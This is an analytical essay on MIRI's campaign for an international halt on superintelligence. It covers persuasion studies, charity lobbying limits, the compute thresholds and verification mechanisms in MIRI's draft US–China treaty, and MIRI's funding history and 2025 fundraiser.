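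MIRI may have more influence over what worried people ask for. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not answered the essential question of what people are supposed to do about the danger. MIRI's answer is an international halt, and it had drafted the treaty before most people started asking. To find out whether MIRI has this influence, pollsters would have to ask worried people which policy they want and where they heard of it.

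### A test that would separate the causes

The closest thing to a test of MIRI's message is a survey that Kestin and Soares (2026) gave an audience before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. The event included a talk by Soares about the book, a conversation with another speaker, and questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 people completed the survey both times. Afterwards, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%, and 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority.

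The surveys were only hours apart, so outside news is unlikely to explain any change between them. But the 89 respondents had chosen to attend a talk on extinction, so they are not typical of the public. They answered the second survey while Soares's arguments were still fresh, and some may have wanted to please him, since he was the speaker and one of the study's two authors. The study had no control group and can't show whether anyone still agreed a month later.

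A better test would use random assignment. MIRI could pay an independent survey firm to recruit several thousand adults and show a random half the "Do Not Accept" film and the other half an advertisement of the same length about something else. The firm should then ask both groups about an international halt, and ask again after a month. Both groups would have heard the same amount about Coxon and Hugging Face, so any reliable difference in their answers would be due to the film.

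The sample would have to be fairly large. For a yes-or-no question on which people are about evenly divided, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 3.92 ÷ *d*²,

where *d* is the difference the film makes. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance. If the film raises support for a halt by five percentage points, about 1,570 people in each group are enough. If it raises support by two points, which is more realistic for a short advertisement, the test needs 9,800 in each.

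The same method could check whether MIRI's message makes bad news more persuasive. The firm would divide people at random into four groups, and have two of the groups also read a plain news report about the Hugging Face attack. Here are some invented results for the share who support a halt:

| | Did not see the film | Saw the film |
|---|---|---|
| **Did not read the report** | 40% | 42% |
| **Read the report** | 46% | 52% |

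In this example, the film adds two points by itself but six among people who have just read about the attack. If it added two points in both rows, the theory that MIRI prepares people to respond to accidents would look much weaker. Most participants would already know something about the attack, so the report would only remind them of it, and the test would probably understate the effect of the original news.

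Surveys like these still make people watch something they might ignore in real life. To test outdoor and cinema advertising, MIRI could list similar cities, advertise in a random half of them, and compare opinion or calls to congressional offices between the two halves. Advertising in New York alone won't reveal much, because New York differs from other cities in so many ways.

Yudkowsky and colleagues gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book to mark its first anniversary, which was another chance to measure its effect on readers. If more than 1,000 people had asked for a copy, MIRI could have chosen the recipients by lottery and surveyed all the applicants three months later. The applicants who missed out would have been a good control group, because they had also wanted the book.

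In its 2024 strategy, MIRI wrote that the effectiveness of different communication channels is hard to measure, so it would try a wide range of them. By the end of 2025 it wanted to hire someone to find out which communications and arguments work. But a staff member, replying to questions about *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, defended MIRI's freedom to try many odd things with a small chance of success "without exhaustive justification of each one". That is reasonable for an op-ed or a podcast, but harder to defend for a campaign with a film, an agency and cinema bookings, because a trial could show whether the message works before MIRI pays to spread it.

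In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng objects to organisations "surveying the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI", and discusses a large study of this kind by a British group. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. His objection has some force, because a group that keeps only the messages that frighten people most will eventually choose a misleading one. MIRI could reduce that risk by testing only arguments it believes, and by checking both whether people understand them and whether they agree.

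### How much lobbying the law allows

If MIRI persuades the public, somebody still has to turn public concern into legislation, and US law limits how much of that work MIRI can do itself. A 501(c)(3) charity may lobby, but not as a substantial part of its activities. By default, the IRS, the US tax authority, judges this from all the circumstances, including the money the charity spends on lobbying and the time its workers and volunteers give to it. Venable's *Lobbying* (2026), a law firm's guide, calls this test vague. A charity can lose its tax exemption for lobbying too much in a single year.

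A charity can choose a clearer rule, the expenditure test, by filing a form called Form 5768. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, the limit then depends on how much the charity spends on its exempt purposes. For spending between $1.5 million and $17 million, the limit is $225,000 plus 5% of everything above $1.5 million. On $8 million, about what MIRI expected to spend in 2026, this comes to

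$225,000 + 0.05 × ($8,000,000 − $1,500,000) = $550,000.

No more than a quarter of that, or $137,500, may go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators. Under this test, no charity may spend more than $1 million on lobbying.

A charity that exceeds its lobbying limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and may lose its tax exemption if it lobbies too much over four years. The Code of Federal Regulations bases the tax on whichever excess is larger, over the total limit or over the grassroots limit. If MIRI spent $300,000 on lobbying legislators directly and $200,000 on grassroots lobbying, its $500,000 total would be within the total limit, but MIRI would exceed the grassroots limit by $62,500 and owe $15,625 in tax.

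It is unclear whether MIRI has chosen the expenditure test. MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), its annual tax return, should show this, because charities that choose the test must report it there. If MIRI hasn't, the vaguer default rule applies instead of the $550,000 limit.

The choice also affects what counts as lobbying. Under the expenditure test, direct lobbying means giving a legislator a view about specific legislation, according to Bolder Advocacy's *What is Lobbying Under the 501(h) Election?* (2018). Grassroots lobbying means giving the public such a view together with a call to action. Most of MIRI's work falls outside both definitions:

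| What MIRI might do | Is it lobbying under the expenditure test? |
|---|---|
| Tell a senator that the world should halt superintelligence | Probably not, because this refers to no specific legislation |
| Ask a senator to vote for a particular bill | Yes, direct lobbying |
| Publish an article in favour of the bill | Usually not, if it contains no call to action |
| Ask readers to phone their senators in support of the bill | Yes, grassroots lobbying |

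MIRI's action page asks readers to contact their representatives, which is a call to action. But it asks for an international pause without mentioning a bill, so it probably isn't grassroots lobbying under this test. If MIRI changed its November campaign to ask people to support a particular bill, the cost of making and showing the film could count towards the $137,500, which would not pay for much national advertising.

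MIRI's larger aim is a treaty. Treasury regulations treat a treaty that needs the Senate's consent as legislation once the president's representatives start negotiating it with other countries. Until then, MIRI can spend as much as it likes telling people that governments should make one. If talks begin and the Senate's votes start to matter, asking the public to call their senators in support of the treaty would become grassroots lobbying, and MIRI would have to limit its spending on such appeals.

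## Could an international halt be agreed and enforced?

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty in November 2025, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. The team believes the treaty would have been enough to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted it then. But it warns that progress in AI could weaken the treaty, and it accepts that governments don't yet want such an agreement.

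### Four ways governments might respond

Six months before the draft, Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, explained why the team favours a halt. (This is Peter Barnett of MIRI, not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) They described four ways the world might respond to advanced AI:

- **Off Switch and Halt:** Countries jointly build the means to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use them. The halt lasts until researchers have good grounds for thinking they can continue safely, which could take decades.
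- **US National Project:** The US government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control AI development everywhere else.
- **Light-Touch:** Private companies carry on with little government interference, much as they did in 2025.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** Countries keep progress slow by threatening to wreck each other's AI projects.

Barnett and Scher then rated the level of each major danger in the four scenarios. One of these dangers, "lock-in", means the world gets stuck with something terrible, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

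| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

MIRI's researchers reject the Light-Touch scenario partly because they don't think it can last. They expect that companies would release very capable models openly and that some people would use them to make biological weapons, which are easier to build than defences against them. Threats of sabotage work only while countries can see into each other's projects, so security would have to keep terrorists out but still let rival governments in.

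The National Project has to overcome seven separate challenges, including staying ahead, avoiding war, keeping control of its AI and preventing a power grab at home. If it had an 80% chance of overcoming each one (an invented figure), it would have about a 21% chance of overcoming all seven. But the same arithmetic also counts against a halt, which needs rival governments to agree, find each other's chips, restrict research and keep all this up for decades.

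The ratings are judgements, and the low ones seem to apply to a halt that is already working. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of achieving a halt separately, and admit that it is "not a complete strategy". Someone who thinks governments will almost certainly never agree to a halt could accept every rating in the table and still work on something else. The off switch is easier to defend because it would also help governments deal with terrorism and other threats to national security.

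### What the draft agreement forbids

Scher and colleagues wrote the draft for the United States and China, with other countries to join later. They estimated that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The main limits are on training computation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The team would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. The draft has these thresholds:

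- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must submit their code and data in advance and use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before training starts.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.
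- For models that existed before the agreement, further training above 10²³ FLOP is illegal.

These limits are deliberately cautious. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the maximum. People could keep using models like it, since many are free to download and nobody can recall them.

Any cluster of connected chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect a well-funded university laboratory but hardly any hobbyists. Countries would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. The limit on chips would make the limits on training compute harder to evade, because 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

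New chips are easier to track. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine that TSMC needs. The draft requires any factory that inspectors can't monitor to stop making AI chips. Taiwan couldn't easily sign a treaty with China, so the team suggests copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

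The draft also restricts research on better ways of training general-purpose AI, spreading training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. The team calls restricting research "normally a bad idea". Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing whatever the agreement prohibits. The closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anybody thought of it. American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

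### How inspectors would check

Scher and Thiergart worked out many of the checks in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), a year before the draft. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of their report adds some newer developments.

Inspectors first have to find the chips. Governments can require owners to report them, and can also go through sales records, look for unusual electricity use and question the technicians who build data centres. Inspectors then visit, count the chips, check them for tampering and install cameras. Countries could start doing this almost immediately if they were willing to let foreign inspectors in.

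Chips could also report their own location by answering messages from several computers in known places. The delay in each answer shows roughly how far away the chip is. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. But a capable government could extract the secret key a chip uses to identify itself and have another device answer in its place.

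Inspectors would then need to find out what the chips are doing. The same hardware can run a model or train one, but large-scale training needs chips to exchange far more data. Inspectors could therefore limit the connections between chips, or watch their power use and network traffic for signs of training. They could also make the operator log every job, and check the log by rerunning some jobs on computers that both sides trust.

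Repeating a small share of the jobs can be enough. Suppose inspectors repeat a random 1% of them, and a secret training run is spread over 300 jobs that the operator has logged as something else. The chance that the inspectors pick at least one false entry is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

This won't catch jobs that the operator left out of the log, though a data centre that uses much more power than the logged jobs need would look suspicious. It also does nothing about chips that inspectors don't know exist.

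If inspectors can't tell what a chip is doing, its owner has to switch it off. That could happen often at first, because today's chips are not secure enough to monitor themselves. Outside researchers estimated in 2024 that good versions of the necessary protections would take two to five years to develop, and Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress more than a year later. Until those protections exist, inspectors would need constant physical access.

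*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, independently supports the idea that verification can work. One scheme it describes would need special hardware in data centres and a jointly trusted facility that could check computations without revealing secrets, and both would have to be built first. The report is more pessimistic about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices, especially weapons, because of the politics.

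### What a cheat could hide

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that finding fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. Their figure of two years for 16 chips makes it easy to work out what a hidden cluster could do, if it ran without interruption and lost no efficiency as it grew:

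| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the legal limit | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, which GPT-4 was the first model to exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years |
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days |

A cluster that inspectors might well miss could exceed the limit in less than two weeks. The agreement can't guarantee that nobody trains an illegal model, but it could keep secret projects much smaller than the ones companies now run openly.

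One of the team's researchers has guessed that chips equivalent to between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s would escape monitoring. Even 10,000 would be a lot of computing power if one government controlled them all. The researcher expects the total to fall as hidden chips wear out. Anyone cheating would also have to connect the chips without being noticed.

Recent experience suggests that tracking chips is hard when nobody has agreed to inspections. At hearings in December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips going to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang claimed he had been unaware of this (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

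Better algorithms are a bigger problem than hidden chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To give the same protection, the 16-chip limit would have to fall just as fast:

16 ÷ 3³ ≈ 0.6.

So after three years, a single H100 would be over the limit, and ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave about two years' worth of progress at once. The team therefore thinks a halt has to restrict research as well as chips.

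Limits on chips won't stop much of that research. Early evidence suggests that researchers developed about two-thirds of recent improvements with less computing power than 16 H100s provide, so inspectors would have to watch people. Scher and colleagues count roughly 5,000 researchers at the leading companies, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They suggest interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing American and Chinese auditors in the riskiest organisations. Whistleblowers and their families would get asylum. The team is still working on a precise definition of the research it wants to restrict. Without one, neither scientists nor auditors would know what was illegal.

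The approach also assumes that humans do the research. In August 2025 it wasn't obvious to the team that existing models could contribute much to building superintelligence, so the draft lets people keep using them. Since then AI has taken over some of the research at Anthropic, which is a large part of why Jurkovic's timeline is short. If a permitted model can invent better training methods, inspectors need to know what every powerful model is working on, which is much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues had warned that this would require more invasive controls. An agreement signed now would probably have to be stricter than their draft.

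### What happens to countries that refuse

A country outside the agreement can't buy AI chips or chipmaking equipment from members. Members can also impose sanctions, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. If a country still tries to build superintelligence, members may sabotage its project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres.

The draft sets conditions on this last option that Yudkowsky's TIME essay did not. Force must be a last resort except in emergencies. The attacker must explain publicly what it is attacking and why, limit harm to civilians, and stop when the danger is over. It may not take territory or overthrow the government. Scher and colleagues want all this in writing because they think a clear threat deters better than a vague one.

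Their precedents include the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's nuclear programme, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These show that countries do attack weapons programmes they fear. But the attackers were much stronger than their targets, and neither target had nuclear weapons, so the precedents are weak evidence of what would happen if Russia refused to join, or if China or the United States cheated.

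The draft is weakest in that last case. A surprise inspection needs approval from the Executive Council, which acts only by consensus and at first has only two members, the United States and China. So if the US suspects a secret Chinese data centre, China can block the inspection. It can also reject individual inspectors. The US would then have to rely on its spies, and could attack without asking the council first. The council reviews such attacks afterwards, but the US could presumably block any finding against itself.

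So the two countries that matter most would keep to the agreement partly out of the same fear as in the Threat of Sabotage scenario, which Barnett and Scher rate as a high risk for war. The agreement would still be safer, because each side would have inspectors in the other's known data centres and a formal way to raise complaints.

MIRI answers that leaders who believed superintelligence would kill everyone would have no reason to cheat, and would accept whatever inspections it took to reassure each other. Enforcement would then again depend on persuading leaders of the danger. A government that was only half convinced might sign, keep a secret project in case its rival had one, and refuse inspections that could expose it.

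The agreement is designed to be difficult to leave. A country must give a year's notice and give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment before leaving. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

### The power of the enforcers

Governments could abuse a system that tracks researchers, concentrates chips in a few places and decides which ideas people may publish. Scher and colleagues accept this, but argue that the present course carries "far greater authoritarianism risk". They write that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history.

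That comparison favours a halt less than it seems to, because it applies only if someone aligns a superintelligence, which MIRI thinks is very unlikely with current methods. Six months earlier, two of the same researchers also rated the risk of lock-in as medium for both a halt and the Light-Touch scenario. They may have assumed that Light-Touch would soon turn into something worse. Still, the ratings suggest that a halt would mainly help avoid extinction and war, and that anyone who worries more about tyranny has less reason to want one.

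The agreement does limit its own officials. In an emergency, the head of its technical body can change the thresholds and the list of restricted research, but the changes lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. These checks protect the American and Chinese governments from the new body, but do much less to protect other countries, which can't veto anything, or citizens whose own government misuses its new powers.

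### How close China and the United States are

MIRI doesn't expect governments to sign the whole draft at once. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement, published in May, describes a gradual route:

1. The US and China promise not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each starts tracking its own chips.
2. They set up direct lines between senior officials and warn each other before major training runs.
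3. They negotiate limits, test ways of checking them and turn the result into a treaty that others can join.

The two governments have barely begun the first stage. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons, a year after the two countries recognised the need for formal talks on AI. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of these talks "modest". The two sides have since agreed to resume talks. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, says the aim is to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, a much more limited goal than giving up the models.

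MIRI is more hopeful about China than many Americans are. Its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, updated in October 2026, collects statements by Chinese officials and scientists. In 2023, China's ambassador to the UN wanted humanity to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In September 2026, a Chinese standards body warned that AI might improve itself beyond human control.

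These statements are good evidence that Chinese officials take the danger seriously enough to discuss it in public. But officials don't ask for a halt in any of the government statements in the memo. They call for monitoring, early warning and human control, which a country can want while building more powerful systems as fast as it can. Yi Zeng, a scientist, has the views closest to MIRI's of anyone in the memo. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and has warned that AI could cause human extinction.

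MIRI also counts the founding of a Chinese AI safety institute, CnAISDA, as a promising sign, and notes that Yi is one of its leaders. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the institute's main job was to represent China in international discussions. Unlike its British and American counterparts, it did not seem to be set up to test advanced models at home. Carnegie saw the institute as a sign that China was willing to discuss frontier AI outside the UN, which partly supports MIRI's reading.

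An older ChinaTalk article, *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, is more sceptical. It argues that China uses the language of AI governance to advance its own interests, for example by condemning the "malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development", which is aimed at American controls on chip exports. This complaint would make any negotiation over MIRI's draft awkward, because under it China could not import chipmaking equipment without American consent. In return, the US would give up its lead in AI, which might be harder to win support for in Washington.

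American politicians have become much more active, but as of 4 December 2026 they had passed none of the main proposals. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligence, the position closest to MIRI's, while Kennedy and Josh Hawley had narrower bills. Senators told reporters that none of these proposals was advancing.

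Hashim and colleagues now see three serious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They differ mainly in how much they demand:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before they release an advanced model.
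- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and hold developers liable when their models harm outsiders in ways nobody intended.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what MIRI wants. It would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, and in effect ban fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, which could be too late on Jurkovic's timetable.

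None of these bills would halt AI worldwide, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy. The first version of the FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors in July, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), but Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

### MIRI's dealings with officials

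MIRI has also taken its case to governments that can't stop the AI race on their own. On 26 November 2025, two years after his visit to the US Senate, Bourgon testified to a Canadian parliamentary committee that was studying AI (House of Commons of Canada, 2025).

He told the committee that the race to superintelligence would probably end in human extinction, but his requests of Canada were modest. He wanted its politicians to say publicly that the race was too dangerous, question the heads of AI companies under oath, and help start an international conversation. He stressed that Canadians could keep their chatbots, self-driving cars and AI tools for discovering new drugs. His testimony was more diplomatic than MIRI's communications strategy might suggest.

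The other witness, the lawyer Antoine Guilmain, argued that many existing laws cover AI, and warned against passing new ones too quickly. He also said superintelligence would not happen overnight. The member who had proposed the study, Mr Thériault, was already worried, and said that a statement on superintelligence by Hinton, Bengio and others "blew me away". In this case, MIRI was building on alarm that better-known scientists had helped create.

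Another member asked Bourgon whether preventing the worst would require a moratorium on development. He replied that if one country slowed down, that would not stop anyone else from building a dangerous system. He said the best chance was to agree with other countries on "which frontiers we aren't going to push".

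## What MIRI spends and who has given the money

MIRI paid for most of its first years of advocacy, including the book and Bourgon's appearances before legislators, with money donors had given by the end of 2021, when it was still a research institute. It did not run a fundraiser for the new strategy until December 2025. Individual donors gave less than half of what it asked them for, but two large gifts early in 2026 more than made up the difference.

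### Open Philanthropy's grants

MIRI was small for most of its history. It spent about $1.7 million in 2015, according to the tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. The Thiel Foundation, one of its larger early supporters, has given $1.6 million in all, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*.

Open Philanthropy made its first grant, of $500,000, in 2016. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that it had strong reservations at the time. It was not convinced that MIRI's approach to AI safety was worth more than other research, and it found the technical quality of the work hard to judge. It gave far more in the years that followed:

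- $3.75 million in 2017, spread over three years;
- about $2.65 million in 2019, spread over two;
- $7.7 million in February 2020, the largest gift MIRI had received up to then.

A committee on effective altruism support set the last two amounts by combining its members' judgements. In 2020 Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the pros and cons of funding MIRI much as it had before, so the bigger grant is weak evidence that its opinion of MIRI's research had improved. MIRI planned to spend the 2020 grant on its continuing research, but before the year was over Soares had written that MIRI's main new programme had largely failed.

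The four grants total $14.6 million, about 46% of what donors gave MIRI from 2016 to 2021, excluding two huge cryptocurrency gifts at the end of the period. Most of the $14.6 million, though probably not all, was Moskovitz's money. He runs the foundation Good Ventures with his wife, Cari Tuna, and its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) lists the 2020 grant at $6.24 million. Open Philanthropy's figure is $1.46 million higher, so another funder presumably supplied the rest.

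MIRI lists Open Philanthropy's lifetime giving as $15.9 million, $1.3 million more than the four grants add up to. Its totals include matching funds that a donor's gifts attracted, which may explain some of the difference. MIRI has also handled money meant for others. For example, Good Ventures' *AI Impacts* (2020) records $50,000 that went through MIRI to the group that later surveyed AI experts about extinction.

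### The cryptocurrency gifts of 2021

In May 2021 MIRI announced two gifts together worth almost $20 million, or nearly three years of its spending. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), the larger one came from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor, who gave 3,001 MKR, tokens from a project on the Ethereum network. MIRI sold them for $15,592,829. The donor allowed MIRI to spend up to $2.5 million of this a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million in 2025.

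Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin made the other gift as a surprise the day before the announcement. He gave 1,050 ether, Ethereum's currency, worth $4,378,159.

Other accounts can mix up the two donors. Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)* credits Buterin with about $15 million in 2021, more than three times what he gave, and its own fact check rates the entry "unverifiable". The error credits Buterin, who has explained his views on AI at length, with money from a donor whose identity and motives are unknown to the public. The same entry estimates that MIRI raised $55 million from 2000 to 2025. That must be too low, because MIRI's tax returns show $61.6 million in contributions from 2010 to 2024 alone, about 42% of it in 2021.

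MIRI's public list of top contributors also doesn't reliably show who has given the most, because it names only people who want recognition. Open Philanthropy is listed first, but the anonymous investor has given more, about $16.6 million including a gift in 2017. Moskovitz is missing too, although MIRI has announced his $10 million.

Buterin's total on the list is $5.4 million. That is almost exactly his 2021 gift plus the roughly $1 million he had given earlier, so he has probably given little or nothing since MIRI turned to advocacy.

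### How the reserves paid for the change

MIRI's tax returns show how it lived off these gifts. Net assets are what it owned minus what it owed:

| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.5M | $6.1M | $8.6M |
| 2020 | $7.6M | $7.7M | $9.6M |
| 2021 | $25.8M | $6.8M | $29.6M |
| 2022 | $1.6M | $5.3M | $23.8M |
| 2023 | $1.2M | $6.9M | $19.7M |
| 2024 | $0.6M | $6.5M | $15.2M |

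From 2022 to 2024 MIRI spent $18.7 million and received $3.4 million from donors, so new gifts covered 18% of its spending. In 2024 it earned slightly more from its investments than from donations. MIRI was not running fundraisers, so the low donations are little evidence of what donors thought of the new strategy. When Bourgon published that strategy in January 2024, MIRI had enough reserves to cover almost three years of spending, so it could change its whole purpose without first persuading anyone to fund the new one.

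Donors had given most of that money when MIRI was still focused on technical research. In 2021 MIRI described Buterin's gift as a contribution to its research programme. The only condition it mentioned on the anonymous gift was the yearly limit, which happened to hold back much of the money until after the change of strategy. The final instalment equalled nearly four-fifths of what MIRI spent in 2025, the year the book came out. Outsiders can't tell whether the donor was pleased with how it was used.

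In 2024, the latest year for which ProPublica has a return, MIRI spent $4.3 million on salaries, about two-thirds of its total spending. Yudkowsky's pay was just under $600,000, up from about $188,000 in 2022 and more than twice what Bourgon or Soares earned.

In the same returns, executive pay and other salaries together rose by only about 4% between 2023 and 2024. Reported executive pay rose from $1.3 million to $3.1 million while other salaries fell by $1.6 million, probably because MIRI reported some of its staff under a different heading.

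### The fundraiser MIRI put off

MIRI planned a fundraiser for the end of 2024, which would have been its first since 2019. It cancelled because it already had slightly more than two years of spending in reserve, the minimum it tries to keep. MIRI expected to finish 2024 with $16 million and to spend between $6.5 million and $7 million in 2025.

Earlier in 2024, MIRI had expected its reserves to fall below two years of spending, but it spent less than planned, and the stocks and bonds that made up most of those reserves did well. It was then projecting spending of $5.6 million for the year. Its tax return later showed $6.5 million, though the two figures may not count the same costs.

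MIRI did not know who would pay for its new work. It thought fundraising might become easier, because more people had heard of the danger and the case against building superintelligence is much simpler than the case for agent foundations. But it might also become harder if the people who had supported alignment research in 2019 did not want to support advocacy, and MIRI said it would then have to scale back its plans drastically. It invited donations and asked potential donors for their views, as an early test of how much it could grow.

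One reader complained that the 2024 update had hardly any details about MIRI's work that year, and asked why donors should choose it over other AI safety groups. A member of MIRI's communications team agreed that it lacked detail. Much of the year had gone into hiring, moving to a bigger office and starting long projects. The team member said donors could reasonably wait until MIRI made a proper appeal in 2025.

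That was a sensible answer, since MIRI would have a book to show them by then. But MIRI also kept hiring for another year without finding out whether enough people would fund the new strategy once the earlier money ran out.

### What MIRI asked for in 2025

By December 2025 MIRI could no longer wait. It expected to have spent about $7.1 million that year and to have $10 million left. Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, so two years of reserves would be $16 million, and its target was the difference:

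2 × $8 million − $10 million = $6 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had offered to match the first $1.6 million, which left $4.4 million for other donors. MIRI also had a stretch target of $10 million, which would let it hire faster and try more experiments without dropping below two years of reserves.

MIRI divided the 2026 budget roughly like this:

| | Staff | Other costs | Total |
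|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | $1.3M | $1.2M | $2.6M |
| Outreach | $2.0M | $1.2M | $3.2M |
| Research | $2.1M | $0.2M | $2.3M |

The figures are rounded, so they don't add up exactly. Outreach includes the communications team, which had about seven full-time employees, counting Yudkowsky and Soares. Most of the research in the last row is the Technical Governance Team's work on how to halt AI development, but MIRI still pays for a small amount of technical alignment research.

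The budget assumed some growth, including $0.6 million to $1 million for new staff. MIRI was very unsure how much it would grow and thought it might spend more than $10 million. It drew up the budget before the large gifts of 2026 arrived, so it may have spent more on that year's campaigns than the table suggests.

The book lost MIRI money even though it became a bestseller. Before it came out, its authors had warned that they would not "see a dime" unless it did far better than they expected.

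### How the match worked

SFF distributed money from Jaan Tallinn in its 2025 round. Twelve recommenders estimated how useful each extra dollar would be to each applicant, then discussed and revised their estimates. Tallinn decided how much weight to give each recommender. Software calculated the grants from the estimates and weights, and Tallinn could adjust the results.

Applicants could ask for part of their money as a matching pledge. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains that the software favours applicants who do this, because a pledge should attract other people's money. The applicant chooses a deadline and a rate, from 25 cents to $4 for each dollar that others give. If it raises too little, it still gets a match for what it did raise, above a small minimum. Gifts from Tallinn or from organisations he funds don't count.

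MIRI chose one-to-one matching and the earliest possible deadline, 31 December 2025. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the pledge to MIRI was $1,392,000, the largest in the round. SFF had earlier awarded MIRI a "speculation grant" of $215,000, bringing the total to $1,607,000. SFF also made some speculation grants conditional on matching, and MIRI told donors that it would receive the $1.6 million only if they matched it.

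Bourgon and Soares were two of the twelve recommenders. That looks like a conflict of interest, but it can't have directly produced much of MIRI's grant, because only $46,000 came from their group of six, the Main Track. The other $1,561,000, or 97% of the total, came from the three recommenders of the Freedom Track, including Zvi Mowshowitz.

Donors had good reason to believe the match was real, because most or all of the money would have gone back to Tallinn if nobody had given. But donations exceeded the match by about $200,000, so MIRI would have received the full $1.6 million even without any one donor who gave less than that surplus. In hindsight, a $1,000 gift probably brought MIRI only $1,000. Nobody could have known this on Christmas Eve, when donors had given less than a third of the amount needed for the full match.

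MIRI took a risk by choosing a December deadline. SFF also matches gifts from very rich donors, so with a deadline later in 2026, one large gift could have secured the whole match. But the December deadline gave hundreds of smaller donors a reason to give before the end of the year.

### What donors gave

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) gives a final count of $1,802,437 in donations. Donors gave $514,853 of this before 25 December and the other $1,287,584 in the last week of the year, including $582,427 on 31 December. MIRI's first count, in January, was just over $1.6 million, and it rose as cheques, employers' matching gifts and other late payments came in.

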